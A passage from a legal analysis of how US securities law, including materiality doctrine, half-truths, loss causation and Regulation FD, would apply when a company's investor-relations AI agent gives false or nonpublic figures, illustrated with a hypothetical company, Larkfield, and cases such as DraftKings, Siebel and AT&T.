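The basic test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from the founder's family and then proposed to exchange its own securities for the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking for votes left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

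The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, partly because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required "a substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In other words, it had to be likely that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The fact did not have to change the investor's decision.

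Materiality therefore depends on what else investors can find out. TSC's shareholders could read in the same document that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court would not assume that they also needed to know that National's president chaired TSC's board. But on April 14, investors know nothing about Larkfield's first quarter except analysts' estimates of $225 million, so a revenue figure from the company's own website would stand out.

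Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% is immaterial. Larkfield's agent overstated revenue of $200 million by $30 million, or 15%, so the rule wouldn't help Larkfield. It might not excuse a much smaller error either. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, accepts 5% as a first step but rejects relying on any percentage alone. It lists circumstances that can make a small error material, such as turning a loss into a profit, making a company appear to comply with a loan agreement, or hiding a failure to meet analysts' expectations. If Larkfield's revenue had been $224 million and the agent had reported $226 million, the error would be less than 1%, but it would hide that Larkfield had narrowly missed analysts' expectations.

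SAB 99 gives the views of SEC staff, not the Commission, and it covers errors in financial statements rather than chat answers. A judge could still find its factors useful because the staff based them on the Supreme Court's test. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts, including the former SEC chief accountant who designed the bulletin, thought it had aged well. But companies apply it rather loosely. Managers often argue that errors well above 5% of earnings were immaterial, and the SEC generally defers to them.

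The staff also regarded a manager's deliberate misstatement as evidence of materiality, since a manager who falsifies a number presumably thinks investors care about it. An accidental error by an AI agent does not provide that evidence.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a bright-line test for materiality. Matrixx made the Zicam cold remedy, which allegedly brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors had reported that some patients lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but Matrixx told investors to expect revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%, without mentioning the reports. Its shares fell almost 12% when a news agency revealed that regulators were looking into complaints. Matrixx argued that the reports were immaterial because they did not show a statistically significant number of cases. HBW Insight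 (2011) explains that the mere existence of such reports does not make them material, but their source, content and context can.

A company might similarly argue that, say, 99.9% of its AI agent's answers are correct. That figure could help show that launching the agent wasn't reckless, but it has no bearing on whether a wrong answer was important to the investor who received it.

### Mergers and other uncertain events

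*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) is the leading case on whether facts about events that may never happen are material. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. But it was in contact with Combustion Engineering, which later offered $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court judged whether merger talks were material by balancing the probability of the merger against its magnitude for the company. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude. The Court rejected Basic's argument that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure, and also the appeals court's view that denying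 a fact makes it material.

Suppose Larkfield's shares trade at $40 and a competitor is discussing an offer of $52 a share, a 30% premium. An investor asks the AI agent whether Larkfield is in merger talks. The agent has no document about talks, so it replies that there are none. If the deal has a 20% chance of success, and the price would otherwise stay at $40, the talks are worth 20% of $12, or $2.40 a share. That is 6% of the share price, and most investors would want to know about the talks before selling. With a 1% chance of success, the talks would be worth only 12 cents a share, and the false denial would probably be immaterial.

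This arithmetic is only a guide. The Court described a balancing test rather than a multiplication, and it has never named a percentage at which talks become material. A judge would also look at how serious the talks were on the day the agent answered, even if the deal later collapsed.

A company can usually avoid the problem by declining to comment, which the Court generally treats as equivalent to silence. But the justices recognized that if a company says "no comment" only during merger talks and otherwise truthfully denies that there are any, investors can infer from a "no comment" that talks are under way. Larkfield should therefore instruct its agent to decline to answer every merger question year-round. If it adds the instruction only when talks begin, anyone who asked the same question a month earlier can notice the change.

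### Puffery and claims to customers

Courts often dismiss claims over vague praise, which they call puffery, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) gives the example of Align Technology, which makes clear dental aligners. Align had called China a "great growth market" and its own performance there "tremendous". In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over these statements.

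Precise terms are riskier. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. The judge let investors sue over statements that Cruise's cars had "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term. The judge dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" because investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was on board.

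An AI agent can easily move from puffery to a material statement during a conversation. If an investor asks how business is going and the agent replies that Larkfield has great momentum, that is probably puffery. If the investor then asks how great, an investor relations officer would know to stop, but an agent may give a growth rate. Context can also make vague words material. The SEC treated "really strong growth" as material in its case against the betting company DraftKings.

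Polek doubts that investors ignore optimistic talk about AI. She cites research that found unusual share price gains after companies made their first substantive AI disclosures in annual reports. This is rather weak evidence against the puffery rule, because courts already take substantive disclosures seriously.

Companies get similar leeway when they describe their own safeguards. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes a suit against Innovative Industrial Properties, a landlord that had told investors about its checks on tenants before one of them allegedly defrauded it. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the landlord because it had never promised any particular standard of thoroughness. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could probably say that it monitors its agent even if the monitoring was mediocre, but it couldn't say so if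 nobody monitored the agent.

Consumer law defines materiality differently. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices US advertising, treats a misleading claim as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice about a product. Similarly, under the traditional test for civil fraud, a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do.

An answer can therefore be material to a customer and immaterial to an investor. Suppose Larkfield's agent tells a shopper that a drill has a five-year warranty when it has two. Many shoppers would care, but hardly any shareholders would. If the agent told 100,000 customers the same thing and Larkfield honored the promise at $60 each, it would cost $6 million, or 3% of a quarter's revenue. Shareholders might then want to know about the cost, though still not about what the agent told any one shopper.

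### How an AI agent's answers differ from a press release

An answer to one person can be as material as a press release. In *Basic*, the Court declined to use a different standard when a company tells something to only a few favored people. Informality doesn't lower the standard either. Hurt (2024), in *Socially Acceptable Securities Fraud*, found that courts treat social media posts much like formal corporate statements. In one criminal trial, the jury asked whether the standard was lower for a tweet than for a press release, and later convicted the chief executive.

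Hurt thinks that this approach needs reform and that an information society may have to tolerate some false statements. Her argument is stronger for an executive's offhand tweet than for an investor chatbot. A company installs the chatbot to answer investors' questions, and many investors will take its figures more seriously than those in a casual post.

The same agent may also give different answers to the same question. Suppose ten investors ask about the first quarter. The agent tells eight of them that Larkfield hasn't published its results, one that revenue was $230 million and another that it was $170 million. The eight correct answers don't make the other two immaterial, because the misled investors never saw the correct ones. The two errors don't cancel out either. SAB 99 tells accountants to consider each misstatement separately as well as all of them together, and the same approach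 makes sense here. An investor who asked twice and received two different figures would have a weaker case, since a reasonable person would suspect that at least one was wrong.

Public filings sometimes contradict a figure the agent invented. If the agent gives the $230 million figure on May 5, a week after Larkfield announced revenue of $200 million, the total mix of information already includes the correct figure. Larkfield could plausibly argue that no reasonable investor would trust a chat answer over published results. Courts generally want the truth to have reached investors about as forcefully as the falsehood, so this argument is strong for headline revenue, which every news report would have carried, and weaker for a figure in a footnote to the annual report.

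This defense isn't available in version A because no first-quarter figure is public on April 14. Such gaps could become longer, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one interim report a year, after six months, instead of quarterly reports, according to the law firm newsletter MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026). If the SEC adopts this, an agent's invented figure could circulate for months before the company publishes the official one.

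Finally, other people may repost an answer. Hurt mentions a 2008 case in which, according to the SEC, a trader sent false instant messages to 31 traders and other professionals, and news services picked them up. An answer from Larkfield's agent could spread in a similar way if an investor posted a screenshot of the chat. The repost doesn't make the answer more important to a reasonable investor, but it greatly increases the number of people who might trade on it. The screenshot may also cut off the small print, and a malicious user could alter the figure, so Larkfield needs its own record of the conversation to show what the agent wrote.

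### Reliance, price effect and loss causation

A private investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove more than materiality. According to Atleson, Walker and Forni (2026) in *AI Claims and Disclosures*, the investor must also show that they relied on the misstatement, that they suffered an economic loss, and that the misstatement caused the loss ("loss causation"). The SEC doesn't have to prove any of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the SEC can make wrongdoers hand over their profits without showing that investors lost money, as MoFo reports.

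Reliance is usually the hardest requirement for a large group of investors to prove, because few of them read any particular statement. In *Basic*, the Court let them presume it. The Court reasoned that the market price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price indirectly relies on the company's public statements. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the misstatement didn't affect the price, that the market already knew the truth, or that a particular investor would have traded anyway.

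The investor in version A can't use this presumption because the answer never reached the market. But reliance may be easy to prove directly. If the transcript shows the answer arriving at 10:02 and a brokerage record shows an order for 1,000 shares at 10:09, a court will probably believe that the investor relied on the answer.

Loss causation is harder to prove. Suppose the investor paid $40 a share, and the price falls to $34 on April 28 when Larkfield announces revenue of $200 million. The investor has lost $6,000. Larkfield will argue that every shareholder lost $6 a share and that the bad quarter, not the chatbot, caused the fall. The chatbot's answer didn't inflate the price on April 14, because nobody else knew about it.

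The investor can reasonably reply that the agent misstated first-quarter revenue and that the truth about that revenue brought the price down. This argument would fail if the shares had dropped because a factory burned down. If a general market slump caused $2 of the fall, the investor could hope to recover only the remaining $4,000.

The case would be different if a screenshot of the answer were widely shared. Suppose it appears on April 15 and the price rises from $40 to $43. Larkfield denies the figure the next day, and the price returns to $40. If investors bought 500,000 shares at $43 and still held them when the price fell, they have lost $3 a share, or $1.5 million in total. They would want to use the *Basic* presumption, which applies to public misstatements, but Larkfield could object that it spoke to only one person. No court appears to have decided whether a company's private chat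 answer becomes its public statement when a stranger posts it.

A false answer can also do damage without moving the share price. If the agent had put revenue at $225 million, as analysts expected, the shares might not have moved even after a screenshot spread. Investors could still argue that the answer had kept the price from falling. Courts disagree about how closely the later bad news must match the original misstatement in such cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Zillow Group v. Jaeger* (2026) describes the split. The Second Circuit lets a company defend itself by showing that the news didn't correct what it had said. In the Chamber's view, the Third and Ninth Circuits make that defense nearly impossible if the news and the misstatement concern the same general subject. The Chamber, a business lobby, urged the Supreme Court in July 2026 to settle the question.

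The truth may also emerge gradually, for example through a user's complaint, then a news story, then a company statement. An earlier issue of MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* reports that in late 2025 the Eleventh Circuit revived a suit in which several disclosures had together revealed the truth. That ruling should help investors if an agent's problems become known in stages.

### "This assistant may make mistakes"

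This kind of warning probably won't help Larkfield much in version A. Under the "bespeaks caution" principle, courts have long held that specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. But like the forecast safe harbor, the principle doesn't cover a figure for a quarter that has already ended.

The warning is still part of the total mix, and Larkfield can argue that a reasonable investor would have checked the figure. But investors can't tell from a notice covering every answer which one is wrong. In version A, they also had nothing to check the figure against. The German court in the Aesthetify case gave little weight to a similar argument, that consumers know chatbots make mistakes.

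A warning can be misleading if it describes a known problem as only a possibility. The Second Circuit considered this issue in May 2026 in *Smith v. Gap*, which MoFo summarizes. Gap's Old Navy stores had overestimated demand for larger sizes and ended up with the wrong stock. Investors complained that Gap had warned that it might misjudge customers' tastes without revealing that it had just done so. The court ruled for Gap because the warning was general and acknowledged that the company had not always predicted preferences accurately.

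If Larkfield's tests had shown wrong financial figures in 4% of answers, the warning "sometimes gives wrong financial figures" would be more honest than "may make mistakes" and, after *Gap*, safer. But *Gap* concerned whether the warning itself was misleading, and an accurate warning doesn't excuse a false answer that appears above it.

Making users agree not to rely on the agent at all would be an unreliable defense for Larkfield, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with its rules. It would also be odd to ask this of users when Larkfield provides the agent for their questions. A specific notice would help more, for example that Larkfield has not published first-quarter results and that the agent has no access to them. If the agent can display that notice at the right moment, it could give the notice as its answer.

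### Silence and half-truths

Leaving something out can also be a misstatement, but only if the omission makes other statements misleading. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule limiting sulfur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. Its shares fell about 41% in February 2018, when it announced that customers were renting less storage.

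The justices held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another SEC rule requires the company to disclose the omitted information. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court did not decide exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth, or whether the other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

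Larkfield's agent says nothing misleading if it declines to discuss customers. If it says that the largest customer renewed its contract last year, and that customer canceled last week, the answer is true but probably a misleading half-truth. Agents are prone to this error because they answer from previously approved documents, and they may have no access to information about the cancellation.

The Sixth Circuit held in January 2026 that omitted facts must have a "reasonably close fit" with what the company said, according to Mondaq's *Half Truths Fraud by Omission Under the Federal Securities Laws*. So if Larkfield said only that it sells through large retailers, it would not have to mention one lost account. But investors tend to ask chatbots specific questions, and this defense is weaker when the answer is specific.

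Chat answers can also omit the qualifications that made the original text accurate. Atleson and colleagues describe a suit against Opendoor, which buys and resells homes. Opendoor had said that machine learning drove its pricing decisions, and investors objected that people were doing much of the pricing work. The court found those statements acceptable because Opendoor had also disclosed that its pricing team reviewed and finalized each offer. A chatbot summarizing the same documents might repeat the claim about machine learning and leave out the pricing team.

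In *Matrixx*, the Court pointed out that companies can limit what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market" (quoted in HBW Insight). A company gives up some of that control when it lets an AI agent choose the words. Each new answer the agent gives may need further facts to keep it from misleading.

### Correcting and updating an answer

A company that discovers it has publicly made a false statement must correct it. Courts disagree about whether a company must also update a statement that was true when made but later became misleading. Atleson and colleagues explain that some courts have imposed this duty, mainly for statements about the future, while others require companies to correct only statements that were wrong from the start.

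Suppose an employee reads the $230 million transcript on April 16. It is not clear whether the duty to correct covers a private answer, since lawyers usually describe it in terms of public statements. Larkfield should correct the answer anyway, because staying silent would look bad in any later lawsuit. But telling the investor that revenue was really $200 million would give one person inside information, turning version A into version B. Larkfield could instead say that the agent had no basis for its figure and that results will be published on April 28. If a screenshot is already circulating, Larkfield should publish a correction, and it may have to release the true figure early if the correction alone would leave investors guessing.

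Larkfield may not know who the investor is, because many chat windows don't ask for a name. It could post a notice on the investor page, but the investor may never return to see it. A public correction would at least limit the damage. In *Basic*, the Court explained that investors who trade after the truth has credibly reached the market can't blame their losses on the earlier falsehood.

The duty to update could matter in version C. If the 12% growth forecast had a reasonable basis in April and demand collapsed in August, some courts might expect Larkfield to withdraw it, but others wouldn't.

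Outdated documents will probably cause more trouble than old answers. Suppose Larkfield cuts its official growth forecast from 8% to 3% on July 28, but nobody replaces the file that its agent uses. On July 29, the agent tells an investor that Larkfield expects 8% growth. The investor doesn't need to show that Larkfield had a duty to update an earlier answer, because the agent's statement was new and was false when the agent made it.

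## What happens when an AI agent gives inside information to one investor?

The company has to give everyone else the same information, usually within about a day after a senior official learns of the leak. In version B, Larkfield's agent tells one investor the true revenue figure, $200 million, two weeks early. Larkfield probably wouldn't violate Regulation FD just because its agent disclosed the figure, but it would if a senior official learned of the leak and the company didn't publish the figure in time.

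The SEC wrote the rule for human speakers. No court decision or SEC order appears to apply it to an AI agent, so any conclusion about software is an interpretation of the rule's text.

### Why the SEC wrote the rule

Companies used to warn favored analysts and fund managers about coming results, and insider trading law seemed unable to stop them. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Dirks v. SEC*, a tip is illegal only if the insider who gives it breaches a duty for personal benefit. According to the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD, many people thought this rule protected companies that briefed analysts privately. The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters on the proposed regulation, most from individual investors who supported it.

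The SEC thought ordinary investors would lose confidence in a market where others saw results first. It also feared that managers were using information to reward analysts who wrote favorable reports. An AI agent has no such motive, but it can cause the same unfairness. Suppose the investor in version B sells 1,000 shares at $40 on April 14, and the price falls to $34 when Larkfield publishes its results on April 28. The investor has avoided a $6,000 loss, which falls on whoever bought the shares. The investor can probably keep the money, because *Dirks* seems to require that the source of a leak benefit personally, and software doesn't.

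### Is the agent a covered speaker?

Regulation FD applies when "an issuer, or any person acting on its behalf" gives material nonpublic information to certain recipients, according to *General rule regarding selective disclosure* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The eCFR's *Definitions* limits people acting on a company's behalf to senior officials (directors, executive officers, investor relations and public relations officers, and people with similar functions) and any other officer, employee or agent who regularly communicates with market professionals or shareholders.

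Larkfield's agent talks with shareholders every day, so it does the job that the definition describes. But software is not a person, and a very literal judge might conclude that the definition excludes it. The better reading is that if the agent is Larkfield's tool, its answer is a disclosure by the issuer itself, so the definition doesn't matter. Otherwise a company could escape Regulation FD by replacing its investor relations staff with software. In 2000, the SEC wrote that a company couldn't avoid the rule by having someone outside the definition make the disclosure.

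The choice of reading could decide a case about a customer service chatbot. The SEC gave the example of an analyst who asks a store manager how business is going. The manager's reply ordinarily wouldn't trigger the rule, because dealing with investors isn't part of a store manager's job. Suppose a shareholder asks the chatbot on Larkfield's drill-repair page the same question, and it answers with the revenue figure, which it found in a shared folder. If a court compares the chatbot to an employee, the chatbot resembles the store manager, and Larkfield has no duty to publish. If the chatbot's answers are Larkfield's own, the rule seems to apply.

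Larkfield could fairly argue that the SEC meant to exclude such incidental conversations. The argument would be weaker if the same software served both the repair page and the investor page, because that software would regularly communicate with shareholders.

### Is the investor a covered listener?

The rule covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, large fund managers and investment funds, including hedge funds. It also covers disclosures to anyone who holds the company's shares or bonds, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information. A shareholder who asks about the quarter in the chat window on an investor page surely falls in this second group.

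The SEC's rule doesn't cover disclosures to someone who owns no Larkfield securities and doesn't work in the securities industry, even if she is about to buy. The SEC first proposed to cover disclosures to any outsider, but narrowed the rule after companies and news organizations complained that it would interfere with ordinary business and reporting. This exception won't help Larkfield much, because few chat windows ask users whether they own shares, so Larkfield usually can't show that the person who got the answer was outside the rule.

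The rule makes an exception for listeners who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. That agreement can be oral, and the company can obtain it after the leak if the listener hasn't yet traded or passed the information on. If Larkfield's head of investor relations saw the answer at 10:05 and reached the investor at 10:08, a promise of confidentiality could solve the problem, but even a minute later the investor might already have sold.

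Larkfield could try to make users promise confidentiality by ticking a box before they chat. Ticking a box might count as an express agreement, though a line of small print probably wouldn't. But *What's the Deal?*, Free Writings' guide to the rule for practitioners, points out that someone who agrees to keep inside information confidential generally can't trade on it. Few shareholders would risk being unable to trade just to ask a chatbot about dividends.

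A professional investor might also try to work out the revenue figure by asking many small questions. An agent may answer hundreds of them, whereas human officers tire or become suspicious. The SEC lets a company give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, it completes a "mosaic" of information. But a company can't make material information immaterial by breaking it into pieces. If Larkfield's agent tells a fund manager the average price of a drill and how many drills each of its four factories shipped in the quarter, the manager can calculate the revenue. Since all the pieces came from one source in one conversation, a court would probably treat them as a single disclosure.

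### Can software make an intentional disclosure?

If a selective disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information simultaneously. Publishing it an hour later doesn't cure the violation. If the disclosure is non-intentional, the company breaks the rule only if it fails to publish the information promptly.

Under the definition in the eCFR, a disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows that what "he or she is communicating" is material and nonpublic, or is reckless about it. Software has no knowledge and is not a "he or she," so on a literal reading, anything an AI agent leaks is non-intentional, and the company always has time to publish the information afterward.

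That reading is too generous to companies. The SEC's release refers to what "the issuer or person acting on behalf of the issuer" knew, which suggests that the knowledge of Larkfield's staff can count even if none of them wrote the answer. Suppose the head of investor relations gave the agent access to the folder that holds the draft press release. She knew what the draft said and that investors would ask about the quarter. She didn't know that the agent would disclose the figure on April 14, but she could be reckless, much like someone who launches an agent after bad test results. If an engineer connected the folder by mistake, the leak looks like an accident.

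Under the SEC's standard, a company that misjudges whether information is material is reckless, and therefore liable, only if no reasonable person would have made the same judgment. The SEC added that a judgment that would be reckless in a prepared written statement might not be reckless in an impromptu answer to an unexpected question. Larkfield could argue that its agent's answers are impromptu. But the SEC was making allowance for people who have to decide on the spot, and Larkfield had months to decide how its agent should handle questions about unreleased revenue, which are among the most predictable questions an investor could ask.

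Repeated leaks would also weaken Larkfield's position, because the SEC warned that a pattern of "mistaken" judgments makes it harder to believe any one of them was an accident.

An agent with no access to the figure might still guess $200 million by chance. Arguably it has then disclosed nothing, because it had no inside information to give. To argue this, Larkfield would need records showing what the agent could read, and without them it would be safer to publish the figure. If the guess is wrong, as in version A, Regulation FD can't sensibly require the company to publish a false figure.

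### The deadline, and what happens if nobody reads the logs

For a non-intentional disclosure, "promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable, and at most within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The time starts once a senior official has learned of the disclosure and realizes, or recklessly fails to realize, that the information is material and nonpublic.

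Suppose April 14 is a Tuesday, the agent gives its answer at 10:02 a.m., and the head of investor relations is the first senior official to read the transcript. The exchange opens at 9:30 a.m.

| She reads the transcript | 24 hours later | Next day's trading opens | Latest time to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 7:00 a.m. | Friday, 7:00 a.m. | Friday, 9:30 a.m. | Friday, 9:30 a.m. |
| Thursday, 2:00 p.m. | Friday, 2:00 p.m. | Friday, 9:30 a.m. | Friday, 2:00 p.m. |
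| Friday, 5:00 p.m. | Saturday, 5:00 p.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. |

If she reads it at 2:00 p.m. on Thursday, the investor could have a head start of almost 76 hours even if Larkfield meets the outer limit. Larkfield shouldn't plan on using all the time allowed, though. If the draft press release is ready and the company could publish by 4:00 p.m. on Thursday, waiting until Friday afternoon might not be "as soon as reasonably practicable".

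If no senior official reads the transcript, the time limit never starts to run. Larkfield publishes its results on April 28 as planned, and by then it has nothing left to disclose. The time limit would not start even if a junior employee or a technician at the supplier read the answer on April 14. Larkfield's recklessness in not checking doesn't obviously help the SEC either, because recklessness in the definition of "promptly" concerns whether the official should have realized that the information was material and nonpublic. She must still actually learn that somebody disclosed it.

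This rewards companies for not looking for leaks. It probably made sense in 2000, when most leaks happened in conversations that left no record and a company often had no way to discover them. An AI agent can record every word, and a program can flag every answer that contains a revenue figure. If such a program emails the head of investor relations at 10:03 and she opens the message two days later, the text suggests that she learned of the leak when she read it. The SEC would no doubt argue that she learned of it when the email arrived.

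A company still takes a risk by not knowing what its agent tells investors. The SEC expects most companies to have procedures for preventing selective disclosure, and considers whether they follow them when it judges intent. A company that adopted a policy of reviewing transcripts and then ignored it would find it harder to argue that a leak was unintentional.

### DraftKings and the post that came down too quietly

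The closest case to version B involved a public relations firm. DraftKings, the betting company, had hired the firm to write posts and run social media accounts in the names of a few senior executives. On July 27, 2023, the firm posted on the chief executive's personal X account that the company was "still seeing really strong growth in existing states", and then posted the same statement on his LinkedIn account. DraftKings had not yet published its results for the second quarter, which had ended on June 30.

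DraftKings' communications staff realized the information should not have gone out. Within half an hour of the first post, they asked the firm to take both posts down, and it did. But the company published nothing about its growth until its earnings release on August 3, a week later. In September 2024 it settled the SEC's charges by agreeing to pay $200,000 and train its communications staff in Regulation FD. According to NYU SEED's *SEC Charges DraftKings with Selectively Disclosing Nonpublic Information* (2024), the charges concerned disclosure to investors who followed or otherwise viewed the accounts.

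Whether a person at DraftKings approved the post matters for AI agents. BCLP's *Social media posts result in SEC fines for Regulation FD violations* (2024), a law firm's summary of the SEC's order, reports that DraftKings staff reviewed and approved the public relations firm's content before publication. That was the usual procedure, and it doesn't establish that anyone approved this post. The SEC also found that the disclosure violated a company policy requiring the communications team's prior written approval. Either someone approved the post without following the policy or the post skipped review, and in both cases DraftKings' pre-approval system failed.

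Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed on CEO's Social Media Accounts* notes that the SEC treated the disclosure as non-intentional, although the firm was apparently authorized to post for the chief executive. If a disclosure that people wrote, and possibly approved, can be non-intentional, an AI agent's unreviewed answer probably can be too. DraftKings' mistake was to treat deleting the post as the remedy. Because public relations officers count as senior officials, the deadline for public disclosure had probably passed by the end of July 28.

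Larkfield couldn't take its answer back even to that extent. It could delete the chat and switch off the agent, but the investor would still know the figure, so Larkfield should publish it before investigating what went wrong.

### What counts as publication

A company can always comply by filing or furnishing a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting important events. It can also use any other method "reasonably designed" to reach the public widely and without excluding anyone. A press release through a major news service usually qualifies, and so does a conference call that anyone can hear, if the company gives enough notice of the call.

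The SEC has gradually accepted newer channels for public disclosure. In 2000 it did not consider a post on a company's website sufficient on its own, but expected this might change. Its 2008 guidance accepts such a post if investors recognize the site as a place to find company news, the post makes the information generally available, and the market has had reasonable time to react.

The SEC addressed social media after a dispute over a Facebook post. On July 3, 2012, Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June, a first for the company. The page had about 200,000 followers, and the share price jumped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Guidance for Use of Social Media for Company Announcements* (2013) notes that Netflix had not put this news in a press release or Form 8-K. Farrell Fritz's *SEC "Likes"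 Social Media Disclosure, So Long as Investors are Alerted* reports that SEC staff formally warned Hastings and Netflix that the staff intended to recommend charges.

The SEC (2013) decided not to bring a case but explained its position in a public report. According to Goodwin's *SEC Clarifies Social Media Use and Reg FD Compliance* (2013), a company can publish through social media if access is unrestricted and it has told investors in advance which channels it will use. DraftKings had not told investors to watch its chief executive's personal accounts, so a post that anyone could read was still a selective disclosure.

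Larkfield should lose if it argues that its chat window is a public channel because anyone can open it and the agent would have given anyone the same answer. SEC staff don't accept a speech at a shareholder meeting as publication if the meeting is open to the public but not broadcast. A chat is even less public, since other investors can't see the answer and don't know to ask. The agent might also have told the next person that it had no figure.

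An AI agent that posts to the public without review could sometimes satisfy the rule by accident. If Larkfield has told investors to follow its X account for company news and the agent posts the $200 million figure there, everyone can see it at once. If the agent posts it on an account that few investors follow, Larkfield has the same problem as DraftKings. Even on the right account, posting two weeks early could cause trouble, because the SEC is skeptical of companies that depart from their usual way of announcing results. Filing a Form 8-K shortly afterward would be an easy precaution.

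### Rewording what is already public

An investor chatbot mostly paraphrases, and a paraphrase can contain slightly more information than the original. The SEC lost a case over such differences in 2005. Siebel Systems, a software company, had told the public in April 2003 that it expected higher revenue in the second quarter than in the first. On April 30 its finance chief told institutional investors at two private events that business activity was "good" or "better", and that the pipeline of possible sales was growing and included new deals and some $5 million deals. Some attendees or their colleagues bought shares, and the price rose.

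Judge Daniels (2005) dismissed *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc.* The chief executive had already said publicly that he suspected there would be some deals "greater than five", meaning more than $5 million. The SEC argued that this was a prediction, while the finance chief had privately stated a present fact. Daniels thought such close attention to verb tenses would force company spokespeople "to become linguistic experts". A private statement doesn't have to repeat the public one word for word, so long as it conveys the same material information. The investors' purchases were relevant, but not enough to show that the investors had learned anything new.

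Under *Siebel*, an AI agent can reword what its company has published. If Larkfield has published a forecast of 8% revenue growth, its agent can tell an investor that the company expects to grow. The decision doesn't help with version B, because the SEC's complaint in *Siebel* cited no specific earnings or sales figures, and nothing Larkfield had published implied revenue of $200 million.

The DraftKings post seems similar to the Siebel finance chief's remarks, since "really strong growth" is no more precise than a "growing" pipeline. The difference may be that Siebel had already published a forecast that showed growth, while DraftKings had not yet released its results. But DraftKings settled, so no judge ruled on the SEC's view. A court might also be stricter about software than Daniels was about Siebel's finance chief. Daniels worried that strict enforcement would discourage spontaneous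 conversation, but a company can program an agent to quote its filings exactly, and little spontaneity worth protecting would be lost.

The decision also limits what the SEC can do about unread chat logs. The SEC had accused Siebel of inadequate disclosure controls, alleging that the executive responsible for Regulation FD had no formal training in it, had issued no formal policy, and had put compliance last on his list of objectives. Daniels dismissed that claim too, because the SEC hadn't shown a selective disclosure and had offered few other facts. Version B does involve a disclosure, so Larkfield would have a weaker position than Siebel. But if the deadline never started, Larkfield could argue that it hadn't violated Regulation FD and that a claim based only on its controls should fail too.

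### Deliberate leaks and disobedient speakers

The SEC alleged that in March and April 2016 three AT&T investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms, one at a time, and gave them internal figures on smartphone sales and related revenue to get them to lower their forecasts. In September 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, and rejected AT&T's argument that Regulation FD violated its right to free speech. That December, AT&T and the executives settled without admitting or denying the allegations. AT&T paid $6.25 million, then the largest penalty in a Regulation FD case, and the executives paid $25,000 each.

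AT&T had told its staff in internal documents that revenue and smartphone sales were generally material, which made it harder for the company to argue otherwise. Larkfield's instructions to its agent could be used as evidence in the same way. An instruction never to discuss unreleased revenue is sensible, but it also shows that Larkfield knew the subject was sensitive.

The SEC did not charge American Commercial Lines, a barge operator, after its finance chief, Christopher Black, leaked a forecast. On Monday, June 11, 2007, the company announced that second-quarter earnings would be similar to the first quarter's, which had been 20 cents a share. That Friday, Black received an internal analysis showing that they might be only 13 cents. On Saturday he emailed the eight analysts who covered the company and told them to expect "about a dime below" the first quarter. According to the SEC's *Complaint*,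 the chief executive had told Black to show a draft to outside lawyers, but Black sent the email from home without showing it to anyone. The following Monday, the shares fell from $27.13 to $24.50, or 9.7%. The chief executive learned of the email that morning, and the company filed a Form 8-K at the end of the trading day.

Black paid $25,000. The SEC's *Christopher A. Black* (2009) explains why the company paid nothing. The company had trained its staff and adopted controls before the leak, and Black alone was responsible and had acted outside those controls. The company published the information the day it discovered the email, reported itself to the SEC the next day, cooperated with the investigation and added new controls.

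Larkfield could copy most of this, but it couldn't blame an individual like Black for evading its controls. When an AI agent leaks a figure, the agent's access to that figure is itself a failure of the company's controls. Larkfield would therefore have to rely more on a prompt Form 8-K and a call to the SEC to persuade it not to bring a case.

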